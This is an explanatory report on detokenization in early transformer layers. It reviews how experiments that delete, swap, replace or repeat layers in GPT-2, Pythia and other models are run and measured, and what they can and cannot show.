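# Detokenization in early transformer layers: what deleting and swapping layers shows

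## What detokenization means and how layers pass information on

Detokenization is the process by which a language model combines tokens into internal representations of the words, names and phrases they spell. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a program called a tokenizer cuts text into them before the model receives it. Many ordinary words are split into several tokens, so the model has to recover the word from its pieces. Research mostly places this step in the early layers of the network.

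Part of the evidence for that placement comes from experiments in which researchers skip one layer of a trained model, or swap the order of two, and measure how much the predictions change. Changing the first layers tends to ruin the output, while the same changes to the middle layers do little damage. It is less clear how much this shows about the depth at which a model uses the identity of its input tokens, which depends on how the model carries a token from input to output.

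### One split word from input to output

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Tokens to Words* that byte-pair encoding, the most widely used tokenization method, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. Because the splits are based on frequency, they often make no linguistic sense. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give examples in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* from Llama-2-7b, a model with about seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", where the underscore marks a preceding space. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

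"Poor" is common enough to have its own token in Llama 2. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split it into two tokens, "_po" and "or", so they can compare what the model computes from the pair with what it computes from the single token.

The model starts by looking up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row, called the token's embedding, is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b. It depends only on which token it is, so the row for "or" is the same whether "or" ends "poor" or "error". Some models also add information about position at this step. In GPT-2, an older model family from OpenAI, the starting vector is the token's embedding plus a second vector for its place in the input (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*). Llama 2 introduces position later, inside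 attention.

From here on the model keeps one vector at each position, and every layer changes that vector by adding to it:

x_next = x + f(x)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and f(x) is everything the layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers exchange information.

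The contribution f(x) has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "or", each head assigns weights that add up to one to the current position and all earlier ones. The head then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at "or".

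As a toy example, let the vector at "_po" be (2, 0) and the vector at "or" be (0, 1), and suppose one head puts a weight of 0.75 on "_po" and 0.25 on "or". If the head otherwise leaves the vectors unchanged, it adds 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.25), and the stream at "or" becomes (1.5, 1.25). The first number rose from 0 to 1.5, and all of that increase came from "_po".

The MLP works on each position separately. It cannot fetch anything from "_po", but it can transform whatever attention has already brought to "or", and because it is nonlinear it can respond to a combination of fragments in a way that it would not respond to either fragment alone. In Llama 2 and GPT-2 the two parts run in sequence:

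h = x + attention(x)

x_next = h + MLP(h)

In Pythia, a family of open research models, both parts start from the same x. This has a consequence for the very first layer that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out: the MLP of layer 0 in a Pythia model depends on the current token alone, so it cannot respond to pairs of tokens. In Llama 2 or GPT-2 it can. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, normalization, that each part applies to its input.)

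Llama-2-7b repeats the cycle 32 times. For two-token splits like "_po" and "or", Busigin and Pinter trace the most important transfer to layer 1, the second layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "or" by an output matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the token that follows "poor". It makes a prediction at every other position in the same way, so the vector at "_po" ends up encoding a prediction of what comes after "_po".

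Since each layer only adds, the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

x_final = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_31(x_31)

The embedding x_0 is still one of the terms in the sum, so information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors note. A researcher can skip layer 5 because deleting the term f_5 still leaves a vector of the right shape for layer 6. Skipping it also changes the terms that follow, because every later layer now computes its contribution from a different input.

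In these models, attention covers only the current position and earlier ones, so the last token of a word is the first position where all its pieces can be combined. The vector at "_po" is identical in every layer whether the next token is "or" or "lish", so it cannot represent "poor" specifically. The same holds for names. Feucht and colleagues observe that a model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it reaches "Needle", since the text could continue with "Jam" or "Station". They add that the rule is loose, because after "The", "E" and "iff" a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower, with two tokens of the name still to come.

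### Where the term comes from

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" to describe what they saw in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. They had trained models of up to 64 layers with a modified MLP designed to make neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers they found many neurons that responded to multi-token or compound words. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Three others responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

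"Die" is a single token, so the "die" neurons don't combine tokens. As first used, "detokenization" therefore covered any step from the tokenizer's artificial units to something with meaning, including choosing between senses of one token. Late neurons seemed to do the reverse, "re-tokenizing" a word the model was about to produce by turning it back into pieces. For example, one neuron fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", the next piece of "stragglers".

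Elhage and colleagues rightly called this picture "very preliminary". Their examples came from open-ended exploration that wasn't meant to be systematic. They judged whether a neuron was interpretable by looking at the text snippets that activated it most strongly, and later warned that one can learn little from such snippets about its weaker activations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this idea more deliberately. They chose 21 compound words whose parts mean something different separately, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched seven Pythia models for neurons that fired on the compound but not when either word appeared without the other. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. In a much larger body of text, however, each of these neurons also fired on many unrelated word sequences. But adding up the activity of three neurons isolated "social security"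 almost completely from everything else in the data. A joined phrase therefore seems to exist as a pattern across several neurons, each of which takes part in many other patterns.

Gurnee and colleagues believe that merging tokens this way is one of the main functions of early layers. But they trained classifiers on neuron activity, which they acknowledge gives limited insight into causes. A neuron can track "social security" even if the rest of the model doesn't use it.

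Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the term from some neurons to a range of layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they used it for the first of four proposed stages of inference, which they define as the integration of local context to turn raw token representations into coherent entities. They list catastrophic sensitivity to deleting and swapping layers as one of the stage's observable signs, so they treat the layer experiments as evidence for it.

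Later work has mostly narrowed the term to mean joining neighbouring tokens. Kaplan and colleagues use the term for combining a word's fragments into a whole-word representation at its last token. Kamoda and colleagues include names as well as words, so the term covers joining "Peter" and "Jackson" as well as "Liber" and "tarian".

### What it means to consume a token's identity

Summarizing this as "the early layers consume the identity of the tokens" combines several claims that need different evidence.

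One is that another position has *read* the token. For "_po", this means that attention has carried information about it to "or". Researchers can check this by replacing the vector at "_po", after a given layer, with the vector from a different word. If the replacement changes what the model computes at "or", later layers are still carrying information from "_po" to "or". If it changes nothing, that transfer is already complete. Busigin and Pinter use this test to find the depth at which attention has finished carrying information from the first fragment.

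A second claim is that the model has *combined* the token with its neighbours, so that the vector at "or" now represents "poor". The model must read the neighbours before it can combine them, but reading them does not guarantee that it will. Attention may bring all the information about "_po" to "or" while the MLPs still need several layers to build a word from it, or fail to build one. Kaplan and colleagues describe the two steps separately for "unhappiness", which their example tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention gathers the earlier pieces at "appiness", and the MLPs then produce a representation of the full word. A suitable test for combination is whether the last token's vector alone is enough to identify the word.

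The phrase can also mean that the token's identity is no longer recoverable at its own position. Feucht and colleagues study this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify a token from an internal vector. They call it "erasure" when the probes stop succeeding.

A layer can read or combine information without erasing it. Attention copies information without changing the source, so "_po" can stay fully legible at its own position long after attention has copied it to "or". The vector at "or" can also represent "poor" and still contain the embedding of "or", because the vector is a sum that can include both. To erase information, a layer has to write something that cancels or swamps it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) reported hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading information from the residual stream and writing out its negative. But this could happen for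 reasons unrelated to joining words. Each position must end up predicting the next token, and the identity of the current token may interfere with that. A failed linear probe is also weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, because the information may survive in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

Deleting or swapping a layer tests these claims only indirectly. It changes attention and the MLP together, at every position, and the researcher sees only the effect on the network's final predictions. If predictions collapse after layer 0 is removed, it might be because "or" never received anything from "_po", because the word never formed, or only because later layers received vectors unlike any in training. The rest of this report examines which of the claims, if any, these experiments can tie to a particular depth.

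### Measuring how far the predictions moved

Lad and colleagues measure the damage from each intervention in several ways, two of which compare the altered model directly with the original.

KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) compares the full lists of probabilities. If the original model gives each possible next token t the probability p(t) and the altered model gives it q(t), then

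KL = Σ p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two lists are identical and has no upper limit. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens. If the original probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the altered ones are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.053 − 0.047 + 0, or about 0.007. The change is tiny. If the model goes from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the divergence is about 0.81. It grows very large when the altered model gives almost no probability to a token that the original considered likely.

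Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure. It is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It can conflict with the divergence, as it does in the two cases above. The case with the tiny divergence counts as a disagreement because the first and second tokens changed places, while the other counts as full agreement because the model kept the same top token despite losing nearly all its confidence. Top-1 agreement also doesn't measure whether the top token is correct, because the standard is the original model, including its mistakes.

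Busigin and Pinter's data provide examples of realistic values, although they compare two inputs to one intact model, whereas the layer experiments compare two versions of a model on one input. Llama-2-7b predicts "ate" with a probability of 82.9% when given the single token "_corpor", and 84.9% when given "_cor" and "por". The divergence between the two full lists of probabilities is 0.01. When given "_corpo" and "r", its first choice is "ison", at 9.8%, and the divergence is 9.54. The researchers also ranked split words by how closely the model's internal vector matched the one for the intact word. Top-1 agreement was 78% and the divergence 0.09 in the fifth with the closest matches, compared with 24% and 1.86 in the fifth with the weakest matches.

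Perplexity scores a model's predictions against a real text, without comparing them to the original model's predictions. At each position the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. If the model gives the four actual next tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the losses average 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that always guesses evenly among four tokens. If an intervention cuts only the first of those probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.005, perplexity rises to about 12.6, so a few badly missed tokens can account for much of an increase. Perplexity can also miss changes that KL divergence detects, because an altered model that does worse on some tokens and better on others may end with the same perplexity as before.

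## How to delete, swap, replace or repeat layers and measure the damage

Experiments on layers need no further training. The researcher runs a text through a trained model and records its predictions, then changes which layers run or their order, runs the same text again and compares the predictions. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't adapt to the change, and the comparison shows what that particular model depends on. A model trained from the start without one of those layers might still perform well.

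### Models, text and cost

Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers throughout four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. They tested the models on one million tokens from random sequences in the Pile, a large and varied public text dataset.

Before the runs they rewrote the models' weights in a form that is easier to analyse. The main change concerns normalization, the rescaling step before each part of a layer. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β. The MLP then multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds an offset c of its own. The learned factors can move into the MLP's weights:

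W_new = W diag(γ)

c_new = c + W β

Here diag(γ) is a matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Lad and colleagues also removed the mean from what the layers write to the residual stream, because the next normalization would subtract it anyway. Finally, they centred the output matrix, which shifts all vocabulary scores by the same amount and so doesn't change the probabilities. In a model with this kind of normalization, none of these changes affects the predictions. They shouldn't affect the result of deleting a layer either, because the factors that were moved belong to the layer that uses them and are deleted with it.

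A model with 24 layers needs 24 runs for deletion and 23 for swaps of neighbours. Lad and colleagues report that each operation took about eight hours per model on average, using two Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. Testing every pair takes more runs, because 24 layers make 276 pairs. Replacement needs two runs per pair, because putting layer 5 in the place of layer 4 is not the same as the reverse. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested all 276 pairs in GPT-2 Medium but only neighbouring or nearby pairs in larger models.

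Much smaller samples can be enough to rank the layers. Garcia used 500 prompts to rank the neighbouring pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium by how well one layer could stand in for the other, then repeated the ranking with fewer prompts. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.949 with 20 prompts and 0.993 with 100. The kind of text affected which pair ranked first more than the number of prompts did. Layers 4 and 5 ranked first with prompts that included code, dialogue and poetry, but layers 1 and 2 ranked first with Wikipedia prose. So a sweep that uses only uniform prose may make some early layers look less specialized than they are.

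Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, used 18 passages of 257 tokens, giving 4,608 predictions for each deleted layer. At every position, the model with and without the layer receives the real preceding text rather than its own output, so one wrong prediction cannot cause the next. The results do not cover the first layer (layer 0) or the last.

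### The four operations as formulas

Suppose a model has five layers, numbered 0 to 4. Let x be the residual stream that enters layer 2, and let a(x) and b(x) be what layers 2 and 3 would each add to x if given it as input. The table gives the stream that reaches layer 4 after each operation.

| Operation | Order of layers | Stream entering layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0-1-2-3-4 | x + a(x) + b(x + a(x)) |
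| Deletion of layer 3 | 0-1-2-4 | x + a(x) |
| Swap of layers 2 and 3 | 0-1-3-2-4 | x + b(x) + a(x + b(x)) |
| Replacement of layer 3 by layer 2 | 0-1-2-2-4 | x + a(x) + a(x + a(x)) |
| Repetition of layer 3 | 0-1-2-3-3-4 | y + b(y), where y is the stream in the first row |

Names vary between papers. Garcia's term for a swap is "interchange", and "swap" in that paper often means replacement.

Lad and colleagues matched each deletion to a swap. If the swap runs the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5, the matching deletion runs 1-2-4-5, so the two differ only in whether layer 3 runs late or not at all. If both do equal damage, layer 3 contributed nothing useful in its new position. They used repetition separately, to test whether late layers sharpen the prediction. They ran each layer in a block of five twice, so part of the order became 5-5-6-6-7-7.

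### What each operation disturbs

In the normal order, the contribution of layer b is b(x + a(x)). It depends partly on what layer a has just added. The layer's Jacobian makes it possible to separate that part. The Jacobian J_b is a table of slopes: each entry gives the rate at which one number in b's output changes when one number in its input changes. Multiplying the table by a small change in the input gives the approximate change in the output, so

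b(x + a(x)) ≈ b(x) + J_b a(x)

Here b(x) is what layer b would add if layer a had never run, and J_b a(x) is what it adds because layer a ran first. In a language model, x stands for the vectors at all positions, so J_b a(x) includes effects across positions. For example, layer b may copy to "or" something that layer a wrote at "_po".

Deleting layer b removes both terms:

loss from deleting b ≈ b(x) + J_b a(x)

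Deleting layer a removes a(x) + J_b a(x), which is a's own contribution plus the part of b's output that depends on it. A deletion can therefore have a large effect because of what a later layer computes from a's output. Layer 0 may not join any tokens itself, even if deleting it ruins the predictions.

A swap gives x + b(x) + a(x + b(x)), or approximately x + b(x) + a(x) + J_a b(x). When this is subtracted from the normal result, a(x) and b(x) cancel:

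change from swapping a and b ≈ J_b a(x) − J_a b(x)

The effect of swapping layers a and b comes only from their interaction. The swap removes the effect of a's output on b and adds the effect of b's output on a. It tests whether the order of the layers matters, not whether they do the same thing.

Replacement is the operation that compares what two layers do. If layer a runs a second time in the place of b, the change is

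change from replacing b by a ≈ b(x) − a(x) + J_b a(x) − J_a a(x)

This is zero when a and b are the same function. Garcia's derivation is similar but keeps only the leading term, which is the difference between the two contributions. Replacing a with b can give a different result from replacing b with a, so Garcia measures both and takes the worse one. Averaging them instead hardly changed the ranking of pairs in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

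Repeating a layer removes none of its contribution. A second run of b adds roughly b(x) + J_b a(x) + J_b b(x) to a stream that already contains b's contribution from the first run. Any harm comes from this excess, or from later layers receiving larger vectors than they normally do.

These formulas assume that each layer changes the stream only slightly, but real layers often change it more. Tao and colleagues measured the size of the missing contribution relative to the stream in Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model. At the end of training, it averaged 0.59 across the ten layers they deleted. A linear approximation can be very inaccurate for changes that large, so the formulas are more useful for understanding what each operation can detect than for calculating the damage.

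The Jacobian also varies with depth. Garcia estimated its norm, which is the greatest factor by which a layer can amplify a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm averaged 17.7 at layer 0 and 1.8 at layer 1, and was below 1 in most of the second half of the model. Swapping layers 0 and 1 makes layer 0 process a stream that layer 1 has already changed, and layer 0 may amplify that change many times. The norm is a maximum, so the typical amplification could be much smaller. Still, layer 0's sensitivity to its input could make a swap at the start of the model very damaging even if the two layers don't join tokens.

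### An example with three numbers

A stream with three entries illustrates the difference between order and function. The stream starts as (1, 0, 0). Layer A adds the first entry to the second, and layer B adds the second entry to the third.

If A runs first, the stream becomes (1, 1, 0), and B then turns it into (1, 1, 1). If B runs first, the second entry is still zero, so B adds nothing. A then gives (1, 1, 0), and no later layer fills in the third entry. Deleting B also gives (1, 1, 0), so the swap does as much damage as the deletion, even though B still runs.

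The formulas agree. B's contribution to the original stream, b(x), is zero, and J_b a(x) is (0, 0, 1), so all of B's normal contribution depends on A. In detokenization, one would expect combining to depend on reading in the same way. Suppose A brings information about "_po" to "or", and B turns the two pieces into a representation of "poor". If B runs first, it has information only about "or".

Two other layers, C and D, can be swapped without damage. C adds the first entry to the second, as A did, and D adds the first entry to the third. Either order gives (1, 1, 1), because neither layer changes the entry that the other reads. Replacing D with C does cause damage, because the two layers do different jobs. C then runs twice, and the result is (1, 2, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1).

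Deleting D would give (1, 1, 0), which is closer to the correct result than (1, 2, 0). Replacement removes one contribution and adds an unneeded one, so it can be worse than deletion even though the model keeps its full number of layers.

Swapping two layers may be harmless because they do the same thing, do different things that don't depend on each other, or do almost nothing, or because their interaction terms happen to cancel. A harmless swap doesn't mean that either layer can be deleted safely. For example, deleting D loses the third entry, even though swapping C and D does no harm.

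### From the change in the stream to the change in the output

None of the formulas above give the effect on the prediction. Later layers may shrink or enlarge the disturbance, so the final damage depends both on how much the operation changes the stream and on how strongly the rest of the model responds.

Deleting a layer can do more damage either because the layer contributed more or because later layers respond more strongly to the loss. Tao and colleagues separated these causes in Pythia-160M by measuring each deleted layer's missing contribution, scaling it to a common size relative to the residual stream, and running the rest of the model again. They did this at two points in training, averaging over six training runs. Between the two points, the damage from deletion rose from 0.072 to 0.122 on a measure of how far the predictions moved, mainly because the deletions removed more. The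 missing contributions grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the stream, while the later layers' response to a missing contribution of equal size fell slightly, from 0.029 to 0.026.

This result depended on the strength and direction of the disturbance, and a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, showed a different balance. It still shows that a taller bar in a plot of layer deletions doesn't necessarily mean the model relies more on what that layer computes, since the layer may just write larger numbers.

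### What to put in place of the layer's contribution

Deleting a layer means setting its contribution to zero. The advantages are that this needs no other data and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Lad and colleagues chose it over mean ablation, which substitutes an average, so that each deletion would match the corresponding swap.

Zero can be an unusual value for a layer's contribution, though. Suppose a layer adds (5, 1) at half of all positions and (5, −1) at the other half. The 5 carries no information about the text because it never changes, but later layers may depend on it. Setting the contribution to zero removes both the constant 5 and the informative 1 or −1, so the damage could come from losing either. Replacing the contribution with its average, (5, 0), removes the information but keeps the 5.

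Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, raise this problem for the logit lens. That technique applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector, which amounts to deleting all the remaining layers at once. They call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" choice, because the network may depend on the average contribution of those layers as a fixed offset. In their own experiments they used mean ablation on single directions in the stream, not on whole layers. They replaced the part of each vector that lay along a chosen direction with its average over the data. Applied to a layer, the same idea gives

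x_next = x + average of f(x)

For studying detokenization, replacing what a layer adds with its average has an advantage over deleting the layer, because it keeps constant offsets and removes what varies with the text. But a layer might add a large constant at the first position only, and an average over all positions would spread that constant thinly over the whole input. Avoiding this would require a separate average for each position. One could also average separately for each vocabulary entry. That would keep whatever the layer adds to every occurrence of the token "or" and remove only what depends on the surrounding tokens, which is the part detokenization depends on.

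The third option is resampling, in which the contribution comes from a different text:

x_next = x + f(x′)

where x′ is the stream at the same depth in that other text. Belrose and colleagues used resampling on sets of ten directions. They argue that the altered vector should stay fairly close to normal ones, because the model itself produced the values. An average, by contrast, may be a vector that no real text ever produces. The drawback is that resampling adds false information. If the layer normally helps to build "poor" at the position of "or", it might now add part of another word there. The damage then reflects the conflict as well as the absence.

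### Whole layers or parts, all positions or some

A deletion of a whole layer removes both attention and the MLP. Lad and colleagues needed this to compare deletions with swaps, and it gives one number per depth, which makes models easy to compare. But only attention can bring information from "_po" to "or". Deleting attention alone is a closer test of whether a layer reads neighbouring tokens:

x_next = x + MLP(x)

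Deleting only the MLP gives x_next = x + attention(x). In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP normally receives the stream after attention has changed it, so removing attention also changes what the MLP computes. In Pythia, both parts start from the same x, so removing one leaves the other's contribution in that layer unchanged. An intervention can also target a single attention head. Garcia replaced one head by copying in a head's weights from another layer, leaving the rest of the layer as it was.

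The layer experiments also change every position at once. When the prediction at "or" gets worse, the cause could be a missing contribution at "or", at "_po", or at some earlier position that "or" attends to in a later layer. Changing a single position would narrow this down. Belrose and colleagues changed single positions in their resampling experiments, but not in their mean ablations. Testing positions separately requires a run for each position in each text, whereas deleting a layer at all positions requires only one run per text. A single altered position among normal ones may also be a combination that never occurred in training, so changing one position doesn't necessarily disrupt the model less than changing all of them.

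### Choosing a measure

KL divergence is the most sensitive of the common measures, but because it has no upper limit, a few very bad positions can dominate the average. For their comparison of deletions at equal size, Tao and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both lists with their midpoint:

JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), with m = ½ (p + q)

Here p is the original list and q is the altered one. Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, about 0.69. In the earlier example where the top probability fell from 0.98 to 0.40, KL divergence is 0.81 and Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.23.

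Top-1 agreement is easy to understand and no single position can distort it, but it depends on how far the original model's top token led the second. Two models, or two kinds of text, can therefore differ in top-1 agreement just because one has more narrow leads. Tao and colleagues' main measure of how damage varies with depth is the share of positions where the top token changes, which is one minus top-1 agreement. In Pythia-160M, they checked for the effect of narrow leads by sorting positions into five groups by the size of the original model's lead and comparing the damage within each group.

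Lad and colleagues also recorded entropy, which describes how spread out the altered model's probabilities are:

H = −Σ q(t) × ln q(t)

Entropy is 1.10 for an even split across three tokens and 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. It doesn't measure whether the prediction is right, so it isn't enough on its own. But it can distinguish a model that spreads its probability over thousands of tokens from one that gives high probability to the same wrong token everywhere, even though both produce a large divergence. Lad and colleagues used entropy this way and found that damage at the first layer spreads the probability out.

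Perplexity measures how well a shortened model predicts real text, so it is the natural choice for someone who wants to make a model smaller. Garcia uses it to measure the damage from deleting layers. Perplexity depends heavily on how much context the model gets and which passages it sees. On WikiText-2, Garcia's figures for the intact Pythia-1.4B range from 12.12 to 15.87 across set-ups. Readers therefore cannot directly compare percentage increases from different set-ups.

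Task scores measure what a layer computes even less directly. Lad and colleagues used HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage; ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions; and LAMBADA, where the model must produce the last word of a passage. A multiple-choice score can stay high after considerable damage, because the right answer only has to rank above a few alternatives. After deleting one layer of Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that the model kept 95.7% of its original HellaSwag score but only 74.9% of its LAMBADA score.

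For detokenization, how researchers average the damage may matter as much as which measure they use. If one position in ten is the end of a split word, a deletion that causes a divergence of 2.0 at those positions and none elsewhere averages 0.2. A deletion that causes 0.2 at every position has the same average, although it has no special connection to split words. Researchers can distinguish the two without further runs by reporting the damage separately for positions that complete a split word and positions that hold a whole one.

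## Reading a sweep: which layers break the model

A sweep repeats one operation at every layer and plots the damage against layer number. When Lad and colleagues did this for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the damage was extreme at layer 0 and low across the middle layers. In some models it rose again at the end.

### The two ends and the middle

Deleting layer 0, or swapping it with layer 1, was catastrophic in all eight models. The altered models spread their probability over a great many tokens instead of settling on one wrong token. The extreme form of this failure is an even guess over the whole vocabulary, for which the KL divergence is

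KL = ln V − H

where V is the number of vocabulary entries and H is the entropy of the original prediction. GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, so ln V is about 10.8. At a position where the original entropy was 3, a model that had lost all information about the text would show a divergence of about 7.8. A sweep value in that region means that the altered model is roughly as far from the original as blind guessing would be.

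We would expect a flat prediction if the later layers could no longer use the stream they received, but the prediction alone doesn't show what they were missing. In Pythia, the layer 0 MLP depends only on the current token, so deleting layer 0 removes at least some computation that has nothing to do with joining neighbouring tokens.

The swap and the deletion are also not fully independent tests, because both make layer 1 run on raw embeddings, which it never received in training. The only difference is that the swap (order 1-0-2) runs layer 0 one step late, while the deletion (order 1-2) omits it. The swap was catastrophic too, so running layer 0 late does not repair the damage.

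Deleting a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting. A middle layer therefore still contributes something useful when it runs one place late. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the model's operations can run in either order, but say this needs further experiments.

They also looked at what the moved layers write. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they compared the output of each attention and MLP component in its normal place with its output after a swap, using cosine similarity:

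cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was generally high, so most components kept writing in much the same direction after the move. In the terms of the earlier formulas, b(x) was large compared with J_b a(x). But cosine similarity ignores length, so a component that wrote the same vector at three times its usual size would still score 1. In the second half of each model, attention became more sensitive to its place in the order in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

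Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some Pythia models, making them high-entropy, as damage to layer 0 does. The same swap left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely intact. No one places detokenization in the last layers, so this kind of collapse has more than one possible cause.

The curves on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA have a similar shape, so the pattern also holds for tasks with correct answers. The scores have different floors, though, because a ruined model still gets about 25% on HellaSwag by guessing among the four continuations but almost nothing on LAMBADA.

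### What the figure of 72–95% covers

Lad and colleagues summarize the sweep by writing that models "retain 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy" without further training. They give this range only in the abstract and do not say which layers it covers.

If the range describes single interventions, it must exclude the deletion of layer 0, because a catastrophic deletion does not preserve 72% of a model's predictions. It must also exclude the swap of the last two layers in the Pythia models where that swap was catastrophic. If the range describes averages over layers, it could include layer 0 but hide the damage. For example, if a 24-layer model kept none of its predictions without layer 0 and 90% without any one of the other 23, the average would be 86%. On either reading, the range is not evidence that models tolerate losing the first layer, and it best describes interventions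 away from the first and last layers.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous, because it can mean how often the altered model predicts the right token or how often its first choice matches the original model's (top-1 agreement). Suppose the original model is right at 40 of 100 positions, and a deletion changes its first choice at 20 positions. Top-1 agreement is 80% wherever the changes fall. But the altered model keeps all of the original's accuracy if the 20 changes only replace wrong tokens with other wrong tokens, and half of it if they all replace right ones. In the main text, Lad and colleagues define "relative accuracy" as the share of predictions that stay the same, so 72–95% is probably top-1 agreement.

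Even 95% agreement is a noticeable change, because the model's first choice differs at 50 positions in a text of 1,000 tokens. At 72%, it differs at 280. At many of these positions, the model may give two reasonable continuations similar probabilities. In Garcia's measurements on GPT-2 Medium, deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, layer 13 by 6.5% and layer 15 by 5.4%. Each deletion raised the average loss by about 0.05 or 0.06.

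### What changed between versions

The 72–95% range dates from the paper's first version, in June 2024, and didn't change as models were added. That version covered 11 models: the four GPT-2 models, the four Pythia models and three from Microsoft's Phi family. The June 2025 revision added two Llama 3.2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, for a total of 16, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The tests vary by family.

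| Family | Models | Layers | Results of deleting or swapping layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 12 to 48 | Divergence and agreement for both operations; benchmarks |
| Pythia | 4 | 24 to 32 | Divergence and agreement for both operations; benchmarks |
| Phi | 3 | 24 to 32 | Divergence for deletion; benchmarks |
| Llama 3.2 | 2 | 16 and 28 | Benchmarks |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 24 to 36 | Benchmarks |

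For Llama and Qwen, the evidence is coarser and shows only that benchmark scores follow a similar curve, so the 72–95% range shouldn't count as a measurement of either family.

Lad and colleagues also softened some of their claims. In the abstract of the 2024 workshop version, they described four "universal" stages across eight models and reported that models with more layers were more robust. The revised abstract omits both the word "universal" and the claim about the number of layers. In the June revision, they called the division into stages a "framework", but in the NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2025), they called it a "hypothesis".

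The dropped claim about depth was hard to interpret anyway. Deleting one layer removes 8.3% of the layers in GPT-2 Small but only 2.1% in GPT-2 XL, so a deeper model may look more robust just because each intervention affects a smaller share of its layers.

### Why GPT-2 may tolerate more

GPT-2 behaves more smoothly than Pythia when layers move, and Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. In GPT-2 it was applied to what each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers had to work with incomplete contributions from the start of training. Deleting a layer is a much more severe form of the same disturbance because it removes the layer's whole contribution.

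The second reason is that GPT-2 divides its parameters among more layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, although the models are similar in total size. Each layer has roughly 12d² parameters, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. This gives about 31 million parameters per layer in GPT-2 XL, where d is 1,600, and about 50 million in Pythia 1.4B, where d is 2,048. Lad and colleagues compare the smaller layers to an optimizer that takes smaller but more frequent steps, so that losing or moving one step matters less.

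Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate what causes the differences between models. A proper test of dropout would train two copies of the same model, one with dropout and one without, and run the sweep on both. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), Fan, Grave and Joulin dropped whole layers at random during training and could then extract shallower models from the trained network without retraining them. That makes it credible that dropout helps, although ordinary dropout never removes a complete layer. Dropout cannot be necessary for the basic pattern, because Pythia was trained without it and also tolerates the loss of middle layers.

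Comparing GPT-2 Medium with Pythia 410M would partly test the second explanation, because both have 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, which makes their layers almost equal in size. If GPT-2 Medium is still clearly more tolerant, layer size is not the whole explanation. That would not establish dropout as the cause, since Pythia also runs attention and the MLP in parallel and handles position differently. The test text could also be a cause. Lad and colleagues used the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, while GPT-2 was trained on other text. The models may therefore differ in how confident they are on the test passages, which would affect top-1 agreement.

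### Earlier experiments with images

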